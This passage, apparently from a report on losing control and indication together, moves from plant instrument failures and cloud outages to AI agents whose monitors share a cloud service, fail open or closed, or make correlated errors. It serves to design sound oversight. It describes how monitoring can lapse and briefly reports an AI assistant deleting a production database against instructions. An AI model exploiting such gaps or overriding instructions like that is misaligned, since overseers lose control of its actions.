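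In the feedwater analysis, the researchers considered 22 ways one valve controller could fail while the plant was at full power. Five would end automatic control of the valve. Operators would have some information about each of these five but no alarm, so they might not notice immediately. The other 17 would leave automatic control working but reduce the system's ability to handle another fault, and eight of those 17 would give no indication.

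One of the 22 failures affected only a display. The controller showed operators a signal for the water level in the steam generator but did not use it to control the valve. If that signal dropped to zero, the valve would still work correctly, but the display would show the steam generator running dry. An operator might believe the display and add water until the reactor shut down on high level. The NRC report describes this as unlikely because other readings would contradict the display.

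These results show that a controller can appear healthy after losing some of its protection. They come from an analysis of one controller's design, so they do not measure how often operators would miss such faults.

### What happens to the operators' workload

When automatic control fails, operators have to control the plant themselves and find out what state the automation left it in. The NRC report describes research showing that people lose track of a process while automation is running it, particularly if the automation has been reliable. Failed displays add to the work because operators have to search other screens for the information they would normally show.

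One simulator study followed crews learning to use a computer system that guided them through emergency procedures. With the system running, one or two people could carry out a procedure while the supervisor concentrated on planning. When it failed, the crews went back to paper, and the same work took three people. They switched successfully, but the failure came early in the exercise and the paper procedures were still familiar. A crew that had relied on the computer for years might have found the switch much harder.

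Delays can cause trouble even if the controls and displays eventually respond. At one chemical plant, a process upset overloaded the control computer, which stopped updating the operators' screens. The operators kept moving valves while they waited for the readings to change, and could not tell that they had already moved them too far. Some valves ended up fully open or fully closed, which made the upset worse, and the unit finally had an emergency shutdown.

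### Experiments with missing and false readings

In an experiment at Norway's Halden Reactor Project, two crews of nuclear operators each worked through five accident scenarios on a reactor simulator. All the instruments worked in one scenario. In the other four, some readings were missing or wrong, with medium degradation in two and high degradation in two. The researchers gathered data through questionnaires, interviews and assessments of crew performance, but two crews were too few for statistical comparisons.

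According to the NRC report, the crews detected the failed instruments in most of the scenarios, usually after someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew and they compared it with others. Sometimes they detected a failure when they operated a valve and a reading did not change as it should. When they missed a failure, they were concentrating on another part of the accident or on the details of a procedure. The failures confused and delayed the crews and sometimes led them to the wrong procedure.

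The operators reported trusting the displays less when readings were wrong than when they were missing. This fits the events at Crystal River in 1980, when operators doubted even the working instruments. Comparing readings also helped the crew there in 1984. Moving a valve to test a reading can expose a frozen display, but it is riskier than comparing readings. The operators at the chemical plant made matters worse by repeatedly moving valves while their screens were frozen.

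Reising and Sanderson ran a larger experiment to test whether people could distinguish a failed sensor from a real fault in the process. Forty-four students ran a simulated pasteurizer in four groups of 11. Two groups used a conventional diagram of the equipment, and two used a graphical display that also showed how the measurements related to one another. For each type of display, one group had a full set of sensors and the other had a minimal set, with the computer calculating the missing values.

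The group with the graphical display and the full set of sensors did best, and the group with the same display but the minimal set did worst. In every group except the best one, fewer than half of the diagnoses were correct.

Suppose a tank has gauges for level and outflow, and the computer calculates the inflow from them. If the level gauge drifts upward, the calculated inflow also rises, and the values on the screen agree with each other but falsely show the tank filling too fast. With a separate inflow gauge, the screen would show the level rising while inflow and outflow were equal, which would suggest a faulty gauge. The calculated inflow cannot provide this check because it and the level reading both depend on the level gauge.

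Graphical displays can also fail more completely than simple gauges. In another experiment, a display combined readings from 35 sensors into one shape, and a single failed sensor distorted the shape so much that it was very hard to interpret. With separate gauges, the other 34 readings would still have been usable. Overall, however, the graphical display supported better detection and diagnosis than separate gauges did.

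### Simulator crews and real surprise

These experiments probably overstate how quickly a real crew would suspect its instruments. Study participants expect something to go wrong, and at Halden instruments failed in four of the five scenarios. In a real control room, the readings are nearly always right, so operators learn to trust them. FirstEnergy's operators in 2003 had no reason to question the absence of alarms.

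The students' results are weak evidence, for the opposite reason. The students had little training and no experience of a real plant, so professional operators might do considerably better. Real crews can also send someone to look at a valve or ask colleagues for help, as Rancho Seco's operators did in 1985. But those operators faced several failures at once, which is much harder to understand than one failed sensor in a simulated pasteurizer.

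Event reports have a different bias. Their writers usually know how the event ended and what caused it, which can make a misleading reading seem easier to recognize than it was. The reports also underrepresent failures that crews corrected quickly, so they are likely to understate both how often instruments fail and how often operators cope. Simulator studies avoid this second problem because researchers choose the failures in advance and record the successes too. Unlike investigators of a real event, researchers can also give the same failure to many crews, although the Halden study had only two crews.

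## Computing outages that disabled monitoring and repair tools

Event reports are also the main evidence about failures of large computing services, although the companies usually write these reports themselves. Between 2023 and 2026, Cloudflare, OpenAI and Google each described outages in which the fault that disrupted a service also cut off information or tools that people needed to restore it.

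### Controls and indication in a data center

A cloud provider rents out computers in its data centers. The machines that do customers' work, such as delivering web pages or running an AI model, make up the data plane. The control plane is the software that starts, stops and configures those machines, so it resembles a plant's control system. People and programs send it instructions through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program can send to another.

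Telemetry, the stream of measurements that machines send about their load and errors, corresponds to indication. It feeds the dashboards and alerts that engineers watch. Customers often rely on a status page, a public web page where the provider announces outages. All of these need a network, and most need a login service that checks users' identities. The network includes the domain name system (DNS), which programs use to look up one another's addresses. Login and DNS are support systems, like electric power and cooling water in a plant.

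The data plane can often keep working for a while without the control plane. BTW Media explains that applications can continue with existing work but run into trouble when they need a new machine, a change of settings or a move to another site. Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, lost its dashboard and API in September 2025, but it reported that its network services were unaffected because it keeps the control plane strictly separate from the data plane.

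An outage can therefore stop the service, prevent people from seeing what is happening, or prevent them from fixing the problem. Engineers may know exactly what is wrong but be unable to reach the system to repair it.

### Google Cloud, June 2025

On June 12, 2025, Google Cloud began rejecting API requests around the world because a program called Service Control kept crashing. Service Control checks whether each request is authorized and within the customer's usage quota. Google ran a separate copy in each region, each with its own database, but replicated quota policies to every database almost instantly.

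Google's full incident report, reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), traces the fault to a new quota check added on May 29. Engineers introduced the code one region at a time, but the faulty part ran only in response to a particular kind of policy change, and nobody made one during the rollout. The code could not handle missing data and lacked a feature flag, a setting that lets engineers turn on new code gradually, starting with the company's own projects.

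At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on June 12, a policy with blank fields entered the databases and spread worldwide within seconds. In every region, Service Control read the blank fields, crashed, restarted and crashed again. The regional copies failed together because they ran the same code on the same data.

Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The new check had an off switch, which they finished applying everywhere about 40 minutes after the crashes began. Smaller regions recovered first. In one of the largest, the restarting copies of Service Control all read from the database at once and overloaded it. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random time before retrying and lengthening the wait after each failure, but Service Control did not do so. The engineers had to limit the restarts and send some traffic to other databases. Google's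 preliminary report, copied in TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* (2025), put the total duration at three hours.

Unlike the engineers, many customers could not see the problem. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled the status page. Some customers lost their own monitoring too because it ran on Google Cloud. Ventrata, which sells ticketing software, told its customers at 11:27 a.m. that it was investigating a problem with Google Cloud, and recorded Google's acknowledgment 22 minutes later.

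The software company GitLab was better placed to respond. According to its *Incident Review*, its monitoring detected all the affected services, and staff traced the failures to Google by noticing that those services all used Google's storage. The company's handbook was down, so staff coordinated through Slack and a separate incident-management service.

Early public explanations were also unreliable. SiliconANGLE's *Identity and access management failure in Google Cloud* (2025), published the day of the outage, wrongly attributed it to the system that manages users' identities and permissions. The mistake was understandable because Service Control also handles authorization.

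Google promised to distribute policy data in stages and to let requests through if a single check fails. It also promised to keep its status page and customer monitoring working when Google Cloud is down. BTW Media, citing Google's report, says the main failure did not directly affect infrastructure that was already running. Customers whose machines kept working mainly lost control of them and, in some cases, the ability to monitor them.

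### A data center in Google's London region, October 2026

A power failure on October 20, 2026, resembled the nuclear incidents more closely. Google Cloud (2026) describes a data center with two utility feeds, a standby utility connection, backup generators, and batteries that could carry the load for about five minutes. Two programmable controllers, one active and one on standby, controlled when the generators started.

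Staff had opened the breaker on feed B for repairs, so feed A was supplying the whole site. At 6:53 a.m. London time, an underground cable fault cut feed A. The generators did not start because the controllers measured voltage on the utility's side of the breakers. Feed B was still live up to its open breaker, so both controllers detected a healthy supply even though no utility power was reaching the building.

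The standby controller was no help because it used the same sensors and logic. FirstEnergy's backup server had failed for a similar reason in 2003, when it took over the stalled alarm program. Staff first tried to fix the problem by transferring the load remotely through the controllers, which blocked the transfer because feed B falsely appeared to be live. The batteries ran out, and servers began losing power at 7:00 a.m.

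Automated monitoring alerted Google's engineers at 7:04. Staff on site restored the facility's power at 7:54 by switching to the standby utility connection. Service took much longer to return because many storage devices had shut down abruptly and needed checking. The engineers held back other services to avoid losing data. By 1:08 p.m., 99.5 percent of customers' virtual machines (software that behaves like a separate computer) were working again.

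The data center served one of three zones in the region. Google designs its regional services to survive the loss of a zone, but several did not. Customers' work moved to the other zones and used up their spare capacity, and some control functions there depended on equipment in the failed zone. In the database service AlloyDB, late notifications delayed some automatic transfers by up to 95 minutes. Another service, Apigee X, kept three copies of its data and needed a majority of them, but a configuration error had put two of the three in the zone that lost power.

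Google was again slow to report the outage publicly, though this time it does not blame a failed status page. Its status feed lists the incident record as created at 9:35 a.m., more than two and a half hours after servers began losing power. Google may have told some customers earlier by other means. It plans to build a system that automatically turns alerts into public notices.

Google had been testing the generators every quarter. A test that removed voltage from both feeds should have started them, because the logic failed only when a feed was live but disconnected. The October 14 test had found other problems, and breaker B was opened to repair them. After the outage, staff changed the controllers to check breaker positions as well as voltage. Google also had the site's staff practice a revised emergency procedure twice per shift and began checking similar controllers at its other sites.

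### OpenAI, December 2024

On December 11, 2024, OpenAI's engineers received accurate alerts but could not act on them. The company ran its products on hundreds of computer clusters managed by Kubernetes, a program that assigns work to machines. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) explains that the company had installed new telemetry software to give engineers a better view of the Kubernetes control planes.

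The software made every machine in a cluster send resource-intensive requests to the cluster's control plane, and the work each request required grew with the size of the cluster. If that work grows in proportion to size, a cluster with ten times as many machines puts a hundred times the load on its control plane. A test on a small cluster had shown no problem. Before the rollout, the engineers had checked how much processing power and memory the software would use, but not how many requests it would send to the control plane.

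DNS caching then delayed the visible damage. Programs needed the control plane to look up one another's addresses, but each machine cached recent answers. Services failed as those answers expired over about 20 minutes. The rollout took 29 minutes, so the software had reached most or all of the clusters before the effects were clear.

Alerts fired at OpenAI at 3:13 p.m. Pacific time, and engineers identified the cause at 3:16, just as customers began to notice problems. The repair was to remove the new software, but that required access to the overloaded control planes. Engineers tried to reduce the load by shrinking clusters and blocking network access to the control planes' administrative functions, and they added capacity to handle what remained. The first cluster recovered at 4:36 p.m., 80 minutes after the diagnosis, and the last at 7:38 p.m. The diagnosis itself had taken three minutes,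 whereas at Rancho Seco in 1985 most of the time had gone to finding the two switches.

OpenAI committed to emergency access that would work no matter how busy the control plane was, and to keeping services running longer without it. It also promised slower rollouts, deliberate failure tests and faster restarts. These commitments did not rule out other shared dependencies. OpenAI (2026) reports that on July 25, 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted an internal service that supported login and other functions. ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex all had elevated error rates during the same two periods.

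### Cloudflare, November 2023, and the same failure again

Cloudflare's 2023 outage is an especially useful case because the same data center lost power again less than five months later. The company ran its control plane and analytics mainly from three data centers in Oregon and expected the other two to take over if one failed. *Post mortem on the Cloudflare Control Plane and Analytics Outage* (Prince, 2023) describes what happened when the largest lost power on November 2.

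The building's owner, Flexential, was running one utility feed and its generators together when an electrical fault shut down both. The batteries should have lasted about ten minutes, but Cloudflare's equipment began failing after four. Cloudflare learned of the failure when its two routers there went offline at 11:44 a.m. UTC. Its engineers could not reach the routers through out-of-band management, a separate connection for repairing equipment when the main network is down. Flexential's first message arrived 44 minutes after they went offline.

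Traffic kept flowing, but customers could not reliably change their settings, and they lost analytics and logs. Cloudflare had expected to lose analytics for a while, but not so much of the control plane. Some services that ran across all three data centers depended on two log-processing programs that ran only in the one that failed. Cloudflare had tested the loss of each of the other two data centers, and of both together, but it had only ever switched off part of the one that failed, so the tests missed these dependencies.

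Cloudflare moved the affected services to backup sites in Europe, where a backlog of repeated requests overwhelmed them at first. Most customers had working controls again by 5:57 p.m., but full recovery took until November 4. Most of the outage logs that Cloudflare would have sent to customers automatically were permanently lost.

Cloudflare then reassigned its engineers from non-critical work to reliability. It spread its configuration databases across equipment at the three sites and added enough capacity to keep running if one site failed. In February 2024, it tested these changes by cutting off the data center. The building lost power again on March 26. *Major data center power failure (again)* (Prince, Graham-Cumming and Hartman, 2024) reports that the dashboard and API were back within seven minutes without human intervention. Many of the same control functions had been down for at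 least six hours in November. Restarting the data center took about 10 hours, down from 72.

Analytics failed again, and customers did not fully regain it until later that day, because Cloudflare had not finished building a second location for it. Customers could change their settings quickly but had less information to guide those changes. Prince and colleagues acknowledge that customers need analytics to check on attacks and see what their firewalls are blocking.

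| Outage | Service | Sight | Means of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, November 2023 | Customers' traffic kept flowing | Analytics and logs lost | Customers' controls down; engineers could not reach the routers |
| OpenAI, December 2024 | All products failed or slowed | Engineers' alerts worked | Engineers could not reach the control planes |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | API requests failed worldwide | Status page and some customers' monitoring down | Off switch worked; overload slowed recovery in a large region |
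| Google's London region, October 2026 | One zone down, two others degraded | Controllers registered a disconnected feed as a live supply | Same reading blocked remote transfer |

### Remedies and what they cost

A separate access network lets engineers reach systems when the ordinary network is down, but it needs its own equipment, connections and power. Prince does not explain why Cloudflare's access network failed in 2023. If it relied on equipment in the building that lost power, the power failure alone would have disabled it. A rarely used access network can also stop working without anyone noticing, as the high-level switch did at Buncefield.

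Engineers also need permission to use the tools they can reach. Cloudflare protects its internal systems with its own security products, and when its network failed twice in late 2025, those products blocked staff from some of the tools they needed. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) also reports that many customers could not log in to the dashboard during the November outage because the login page used a Cloudflare service that had also failed.

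Cloudflare has since created emergency login routes for 18 important services. Cloudflare (2026) says that only a handful of people could previously use its emergency access, and with few tools. Wider access speeds up repairs, but an intruder might also use any of the extra routes around the normal checks. Someone has to guard these routes, keep them working and decide who may use them.

Hosting the status page with another provider would have avoided part of Google's delay in June 2025. A cloud company that does this would have to pay for the outside service, keep separate logins for it, and have a way to post accurate information during an outage. In October 2026, the first notice apparently took hours to appear. Automatic notices are faster, but they can raise false alarms or give the wrong cause.

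Staged rollout limits a bad change to a few machines or customers at first. It works only if the fault appears before the next stage begins. At OpenAI, pauses of a few minutes between stages would have been too short, because cached addresses could hide the damage for up to 20 minutes. Google staged its code but not the data that triggered the fault. Cloudflare also staged its code but not its configuration changes, and both of its late-2025 outages began when it sent such a change to its whole network within seconds.

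Slowing such changes can delay security fixes. One of the two Cloudflare changes was meant to protect customers from a newly discovered software vulnerability. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually, and for one major system it starts with non-paying customers, which shifts some of the risk to them from paying customers.

Drills can reveal dependencies that nobody has documented. *Worth Reading* (2023), a network engineer's comment on Cloudflare's first power failure, argues that only a full disaster-recovery test will uncover them. Cloudflare's February 2024 drill exposed a flaw in the Oregon log system, but customers noticed nothing because a backup in Amsterdam took over. Such drills need spare capacity and a lot of staff time. More than 200 people took part in Cloudflare's April 2026 drill, which was held to practice using its emergency access.

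Even a full shutdown does not reproduce every fault. Google Cloud (2026) attributes an outage of nearly 15 hours at a Dutch data center in July 2026 to a three-millisecond voltage drop and the utility breaker's response to it. A drill that switches the power off cleanly might not reveal that weakness, and it would not have revealed the dead batteries at Nine Mile Point.

Safety improvements can also introduce faults. In *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, Hochstein (2026) points out that Cloudflare was automating a risky manual operation when a bug in the automation caused the February 2026 outage. About 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses disappeared from Cloudflare's network, but the dashboard still worked, and some customers used it to restore their own service (Cloudflare, 2026). In a related incident in July, an infrastructure provider's automatic defenses against attack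 traffic caused a second wave of disruption at OpenAI after the service had begun to recover from a network fault (OpenAI, 2026).

### Gaps in the companies' accounts

These companies decide what to investigate and publish, whereas NRC teams could question operators and test equipment. The companies are often frank about mistakes, but outsiders can rarely check their reports or learn about failures they chose not to describe. After a network failure in Oregon on August 20, 2026, Google Cloud (2026) said in a preliminary report that the full analysis would give the proportion of projects affected, but the final report did not include it.

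A company may also lack facts that only its suppliers have. Prince labeled part of his 2023 account "informed speculation" because Flexential had not answered Cloudflare's questions. Flexential employees unofficially provided some details, including a claim that the only technician on duty had been in the job for a week.

The reported length of an outage depends on what the writer counts. Cloudflare reported about two hours and ten minutes of significant traffic failures on November 18, 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's newsletter article *Cloudflare takes down half the internet* gives six hours for the same outage and lists ChatGPT and Claude among the affected services.

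None of these outages required an AI system to act in the world. When ChatGPT stops answering, its users lose a service, but nothing keeps heating up the way a reactor core does after shutdown. An outage would be more dangerous if it disabled the monitor meant to stop an AI agent while the agent kept operating equipment or moving money.

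## AI agents and monitors that run on the same service

An AI agent is a program that uses a model to choose actions and carries them out through other software. An agent that operates plant equipment may have a monitor, which is a program, another model or a person that checks its actions and can stop them. If the agent and the monitor rely on the same cloud service, that service is a shared serving dependency, meaning something needed to run an AI model for its users. One outage could then disable both the agent's control and the monitor's oversight, much as a short circuit removed control and indication at Crystal River in 1980.

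### Where AI controls equipment and where it advises

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the fullest official account of AI in industrial control. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with other US agencies and agencies from six other countries. It sorts established and potential uses of AI by level, from sensors and valves at the bottom to office networks at the top.

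In most of the uses it lists, models only give advice. They look for early signs of faulty equipment, predict when machines will need maintenance and make recommendations to operators. Small models inside some modern local controllers come closest to direct control. They detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a process in a known safe state. Because these models run in the plant, a cloud outage would not necessarily stop them.

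Large language models are typically used in office networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Using a cloud-based language model to set valves is therefore not typical today, although CISA expects more devices with AI that can change how equipment is controlled. CISA's guidance does not identify individual plants, so it cannot show how many already let AI operate equipment directly.

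CISA's voluntary guidance recommends that every process using AI be able to return to traditional automation or manual control. It advises owners to set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's outputs become unsafe. It also advises them to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. According to the guidance, language models almost certainly should not make safety decisions in a plant. The guidance also suggests asking vendors whether their products can work without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

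Returning to manual control can be difficult. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, so the longer the AI works well, the less able they may be to take over. Regular practice would help, and might have helped at Rancho Seco, where operators had never rehearsed a complete loss of control system power.

In the guidance, CISA asks owners to list their AI components and everything that relies on them, but does not specifically ask whether an AI system and its monitor need the same service. Following one of its examples could add a shared dependency. For a maintenance system that can read plant data but not change anything, CISA says the displays that track the AI should ideally be part of the operators' existing screens. This is convenient, but if those screens failed, operators would lose their view of both the plant and the AI.

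### Four things an agent and its monitor can share

The most obvious shared component is the model endpoint, the address where programs send requests to a model. If it goes down, an agent and a monitor that both use it stop together. It can also fail for only one of them. For example, if the provider limits how many requests a customer can send per minute, a busy agent might use up the allowance and leave the monitor's requests unanswered.

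An AI agent and its monitor may use separate endpoints but still depend on the same computing cluster, network or login service. If the login service fails, a program that has already logged in may keep working until its session expires, while one that has just restarted cannot log in. Whether the agent or the monitor keeps running could then depend on when each last logged in or restarted.

Shared logs or sensor data cause a different problem, because both programs keep running and appear healthy while they are wrong about the plant. If the agent writes "valve closed" in its log as soon as it sends the command, a monitor that reads only this log cannot tell whether the valve moved. The operators at Crystal River had similar trouble in 1991, when a valve's position lights showed it closed while it was partly open.

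Finally, the agent and the monitor may use the same model, or models with similar training, so both may reach the same wrong conclusion even when they receive accurate data. Running a second copy of the model in another company's data center would protect against an outage but not against this shared error.

### A tank in four kinds of trouble

In this hypothetical example, a chemical plant stores solvent in a 1,000-cubic-meter tank. A pipeline fills the tank, and the process draws 200 cubic meters an hour. An agent in the cloud chooses the inflow rate, and a controller at the plant keeps the inlet valve set to the last rate the agent requested. A monitor on the same cloud service must approve each command.

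A level gauge sends readings through a computer at the plant, called the gateway, to a cloud database. The agent, the monitor and the operator's dashboard all use that database. The gauge is also wired to a panel beside the tank, where the operator can set the valve by hand.

At 1:00 p.m. the tank holds 700 cubic meters, and the agent raises the inflow to 300 cubic meters an hour. The tank now gains 100 cubic meters an hour. The agent plans to cut the inflow to 200 at 3:00, when the tank will hold 900. Without that cut, the tank will overflow at 4:00.

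| Case | Process | Agent | Monitor | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cloud outage | Tank keeps filling | Stopped | Stopped | Dashboard frozen; panel correct |
| Monitor times out | Depends on whether unchecked commands go ahead | Running | Not answering | Dashboard correct, but may not show the monitor's failure |
| Level data frozen at the gateway | Tank fills while the recorded level stays the same | Running on a false level | Running on the same false level | Dashboard false; panel correct |
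| Link to the plant lost | Tank keeps filling | Running, but cannot see or control the tank | Running, but cannot see the tank | Dashboard frozen; panel correct |

**Total outage.** The cloud service fails at 1:05, and the plant's controller continues to deliver 300 cubic meters an hour. The operator has nearly three hours to act, which is plenty if they know about the outage. But the dashboard has frozen at about 71 percent, and a steady tank could produce the same reading. Waiting for the service to return would be risky, since OpenAI's outage in December 2024 lasted more than four hours.

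The monitor stops responding at 1:30, when the tank holds 750 cubic meters. The agent then misjudges demand and requests an inflow of 500. If the plant executes the command unchecked, the tank overflows at 2:20. If the plant blocks it, the inflow stays at 300. But if the monitor is still unavailable at 3:00, the plant also blocks the agent's command to cut the inflow, and the tank overflows at 4:00.

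In the frozen-data case, the gateway keeps sending the same reading of 700 from 1:00 onward. By 2:00 the tank actually holds 800. The agent wrongly concludes that the process is drawing more solvent than expected and raises the inflow to 400. The monitor also has a reading of 700, so it approves the command, and the tank overflows at 3:00. Comparing the level with the flows could expose the error, as it could have at Buncefield.

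**Lost link.** The tank behaves as it does in the total outage, but anyone checking the cloud service would find the agent and the monitor running normally. Reconnecting can cause further trouble if the network has stored old commands. Suppose the operator cuts the inflow to 100 by hand at 2:30, and the network stores the agent's 3:00 command to set it to 200 until the link returns at 3:30. The old command would then override the operator. That would be harmless here because the process draws 200, but an old command for 500 could be dangerous.

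The plant could handle two of these cases with a fallback in its controller. If the controller received nothing from the agent for ten minutes, it would return to ordinary level control, using the gauge directly. After a total outage or a lost link at 1:05, it would take over at 1:15, when the tank held 725 cubic meters. Closing the inlet instead would be a worse fallback, because the process would run out of solvent in just over three and a half hours.

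This fallback would not help in the other two cases, because the agent is still sending commands. A separate high-level switch that closed the inlet could prevent the overflow in all four cases, because it would respond to the tank's level whatever the cause. Staff would have to keep the switch working, and it would need its own sensor.

### Does an agent without its model just stop?

An outage is less dangerous for some systems than this example suggests. An agent that loses its model cannot choose new actions, so if it only adjusts set points within safe limits while ordinary controllers do the rest, an outage should leave the plant to those controllers. The danger is also lower for systems that only give advice. If a maintenance model goes offline for an afternoon, staff can usually inspect the machine later.

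The objection is weaker when the process depends on the agent's next decision. When the agent stops, its last command stays in force, and a command that was right at 1:00 can be dangerous by 4:00. The reactor at Rancho Seco overcooled in 1985 because valves stayed half open after their control system lost power. The tank takes hours to overflow, but other processes can become dangerous within minutes.

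Besides the model, an agent also includes ordinary software that sends commands, waits for replies and decides what to do after an error. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same tasks with and without deliberate faults, such as tools that time out. It measures "fault robustness" as the success rate with faults divided by the success rate without them, capped at 1. An agent that retries or finds another method scores better than one that gives up.

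Retrying a failed command is sensible for many office tasks, but it needs care in a plant. Suppose a command to add 50 cubic meters reaches the controller but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that retries the command will add another 50. A command to set the inflow to a fixed rate is safer, because repeating it changes nothing.

The objection is weakest for partial outages. Troubleshooting advice on Microsoft's website describes responses that hang for up to 600 seconds and suggests testing another model or region. If a monitor used the slow model and gave up after 30 seconds, an agent using a different model could still be working.

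An agent is more likely to run without its monitor when the two use separate services. Suppose each model endpoint is unavailable 0.1% of the time. If the agent and the monitor share an endpoint, a complete outage stops both. If they use separate endpoints that fail independently, the agent runs without its monitor about 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, but the two are far less likely to be unavailable together. Separate services are therefore safer only if the plant also controls what the agent may do when the monitor is unavailable.

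None of the cloud outages described earlier is known to have disabled both an agent's control of equipment and oversight of the agent at the same time. Rabanser and colleagues cite several failures by AI agents, including one in which the software company Replit's assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, but none was an outage of the service running the agent. The danger of losing both control and oversight is therefore inferred from how the systems work and from similar failures in plants and data centers. The lack of a known case is weak reassurance, because a company might never publish such a failure.

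### When the monitor is unavailable

A fail-open monitor lets actions go ahead when it is unavailable, while a fail-closed monitor blocks them. Microsoft's content filter for AI models shows how a developer might get a fail-open monitor without intending to. The filter runs the user's request and the model's answer through classifiers that look for harmful content such as hate and violence. If it finds any, the developer's program receives either an error or an answer marked as filtered, according to Microsoft.

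Microsoft also advises developers to check the filter's results for errors, which suggests that an answer can arrive even when filtering has failed. A program that looks only for a refusal would then treat an unchecked answer as approved. To fail closed, the program would have to block any answer that came without confirmation that the filter had run. The filter was not designed to judge valve commands, but anyone building a plant monitor must also decide how to treat a missing result.

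Human approval is usually fail-closed, meaning that a recommendation isn't carried out unless someone approves it. CISA suggests sending an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing change-approval procedure. This works well for a maintenance schedule that can wait until morning, but less well for a tank that needs its inflow cut within the hour.

Neither choice is always safe. In the tank example, the fail-open monitor let a bad command through at 1:30, and the fail-closed monitor blocked a necessary one at 3:00. As a compromise, the plant's own controller can keep a short list of actions that need no approval. For the tank, the list could include reducing the inflow and returning to ordinary level control, while any increase in inflow would have to wait for the monitor.

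Engineers would have to make that list separately for each process. Reducing the flow is reasonable when the danger is an overflow, but at Crystal River in 1980, cutting off the emergency injection too early could have uncovered the fuel. The list could also be wrong for the same process when conditions change. If the tank were nearly empty, reducing the inflow could leave the process without solvent.

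### Models that make the same mistakes

A monitor that is always available can still approve a bad command if it makes the same mistake as the agent. Knight and Leveson found in 1986 that separately written programs often failed on the same inputs. Recent studies have found a similar pattern in language models.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models and 14,042 questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average. Picking among the wrong answers at random would have produced a match 33 percent of the time. In a second dataset of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

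Even unrelated models can give the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. Both might choose the same badly worded option, for example. This matters for explaining the overlap, but a monitor that shares the agent's mistake is equally unhelpful whatever the reason.

Kim and colleagues also found that models shared more errors when they came from the same company and when they were more accurate. Buying from different companies did not guarantee independent errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

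Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges, a job closer to a monitor's. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each had to pick the better response in 400 pairs. They were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they erred on the same pair 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

Suppose a plant's AI agent and its monitor each make the wrong decision 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, the monitor would miss 8 percent of the agent's errors. If they erred together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance, it would miss about 62 percent. These figures are illustrative, since judging a pair of responses is not the same as checking a valve command.

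Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether each second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most often chosen by 100 people. A standard formula estimates how many independent judges the panel was worth:

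effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The panel had k = 9 judges, and the average correlation between their errors was r = 0.391, so the panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli calculated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94 percent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when the judges were unanimous, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time.

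Some of these errors may come from ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But ambiguity is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only about 2.5 votes on another task, where it was right 88.7 percent of the time.

A majority vote can do worse than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but the vote often failed to select the correct answer. A plant might therefore do better to call the operator when the models disagree, though frequent disagreement would mean many calls.

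A monitor's confidence may not reveal a shared mistake. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes an exploratory test in which GPT-4.1 and several Claude models answered 46 difficult science questions. All four models were wrong on six of the questions, and they sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence. The test had too few questions to show how often this happens in general.

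#### Choosing a more independent monitor

Pairing models of different strengths can reduce the overlap in their errors, but this helps only if the added models are accurate enough. Hossain and colleagues found that the errors of the leading models had little correlation with those of smaller models whose weights are public. Adding five smaller judges to six leading ones made the panel equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9. On the 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models from different companies. The mixed panel did better on a second dataset.

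In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to identify independent models before using them. They used file compression to estimate how differently 38 models produce text, since two texts with similar patterns compress better together. They then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. After correction for chance, shared failure was 48 percent lower among the most different pairs than among the most similar. Tieman and Markou have not yet tested whether choosing models this way makes a combined system more reliable.

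All these studies used questions, sentences or written responses, so their error rates may not apply to a plant. A monitor may also have an easier task than the agent it checks. For example, checking that an inflow is below 350 cubic meters an hour is much simpler than planning a day's inflow. That check does not need a language model, because a fixed limit in the plant's controller could do it. The limit would not share the agent's endpoint or training, and it would work during a cloud outage.

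However, a fixed limit would not catch every bad plan. In the example, an inflow of 300 was safe for two hours but dangerous after three, so a limit of 350 would never have blocked it. A language model could flag that the plan depended on a later cut in inflow that might not happen. The two kinds of monitor are therefore useful together, but the fixed limits and the high-level switch must still provide protection if the models make the same mistake.

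### Bulletin 79-27's questions applied to the tank

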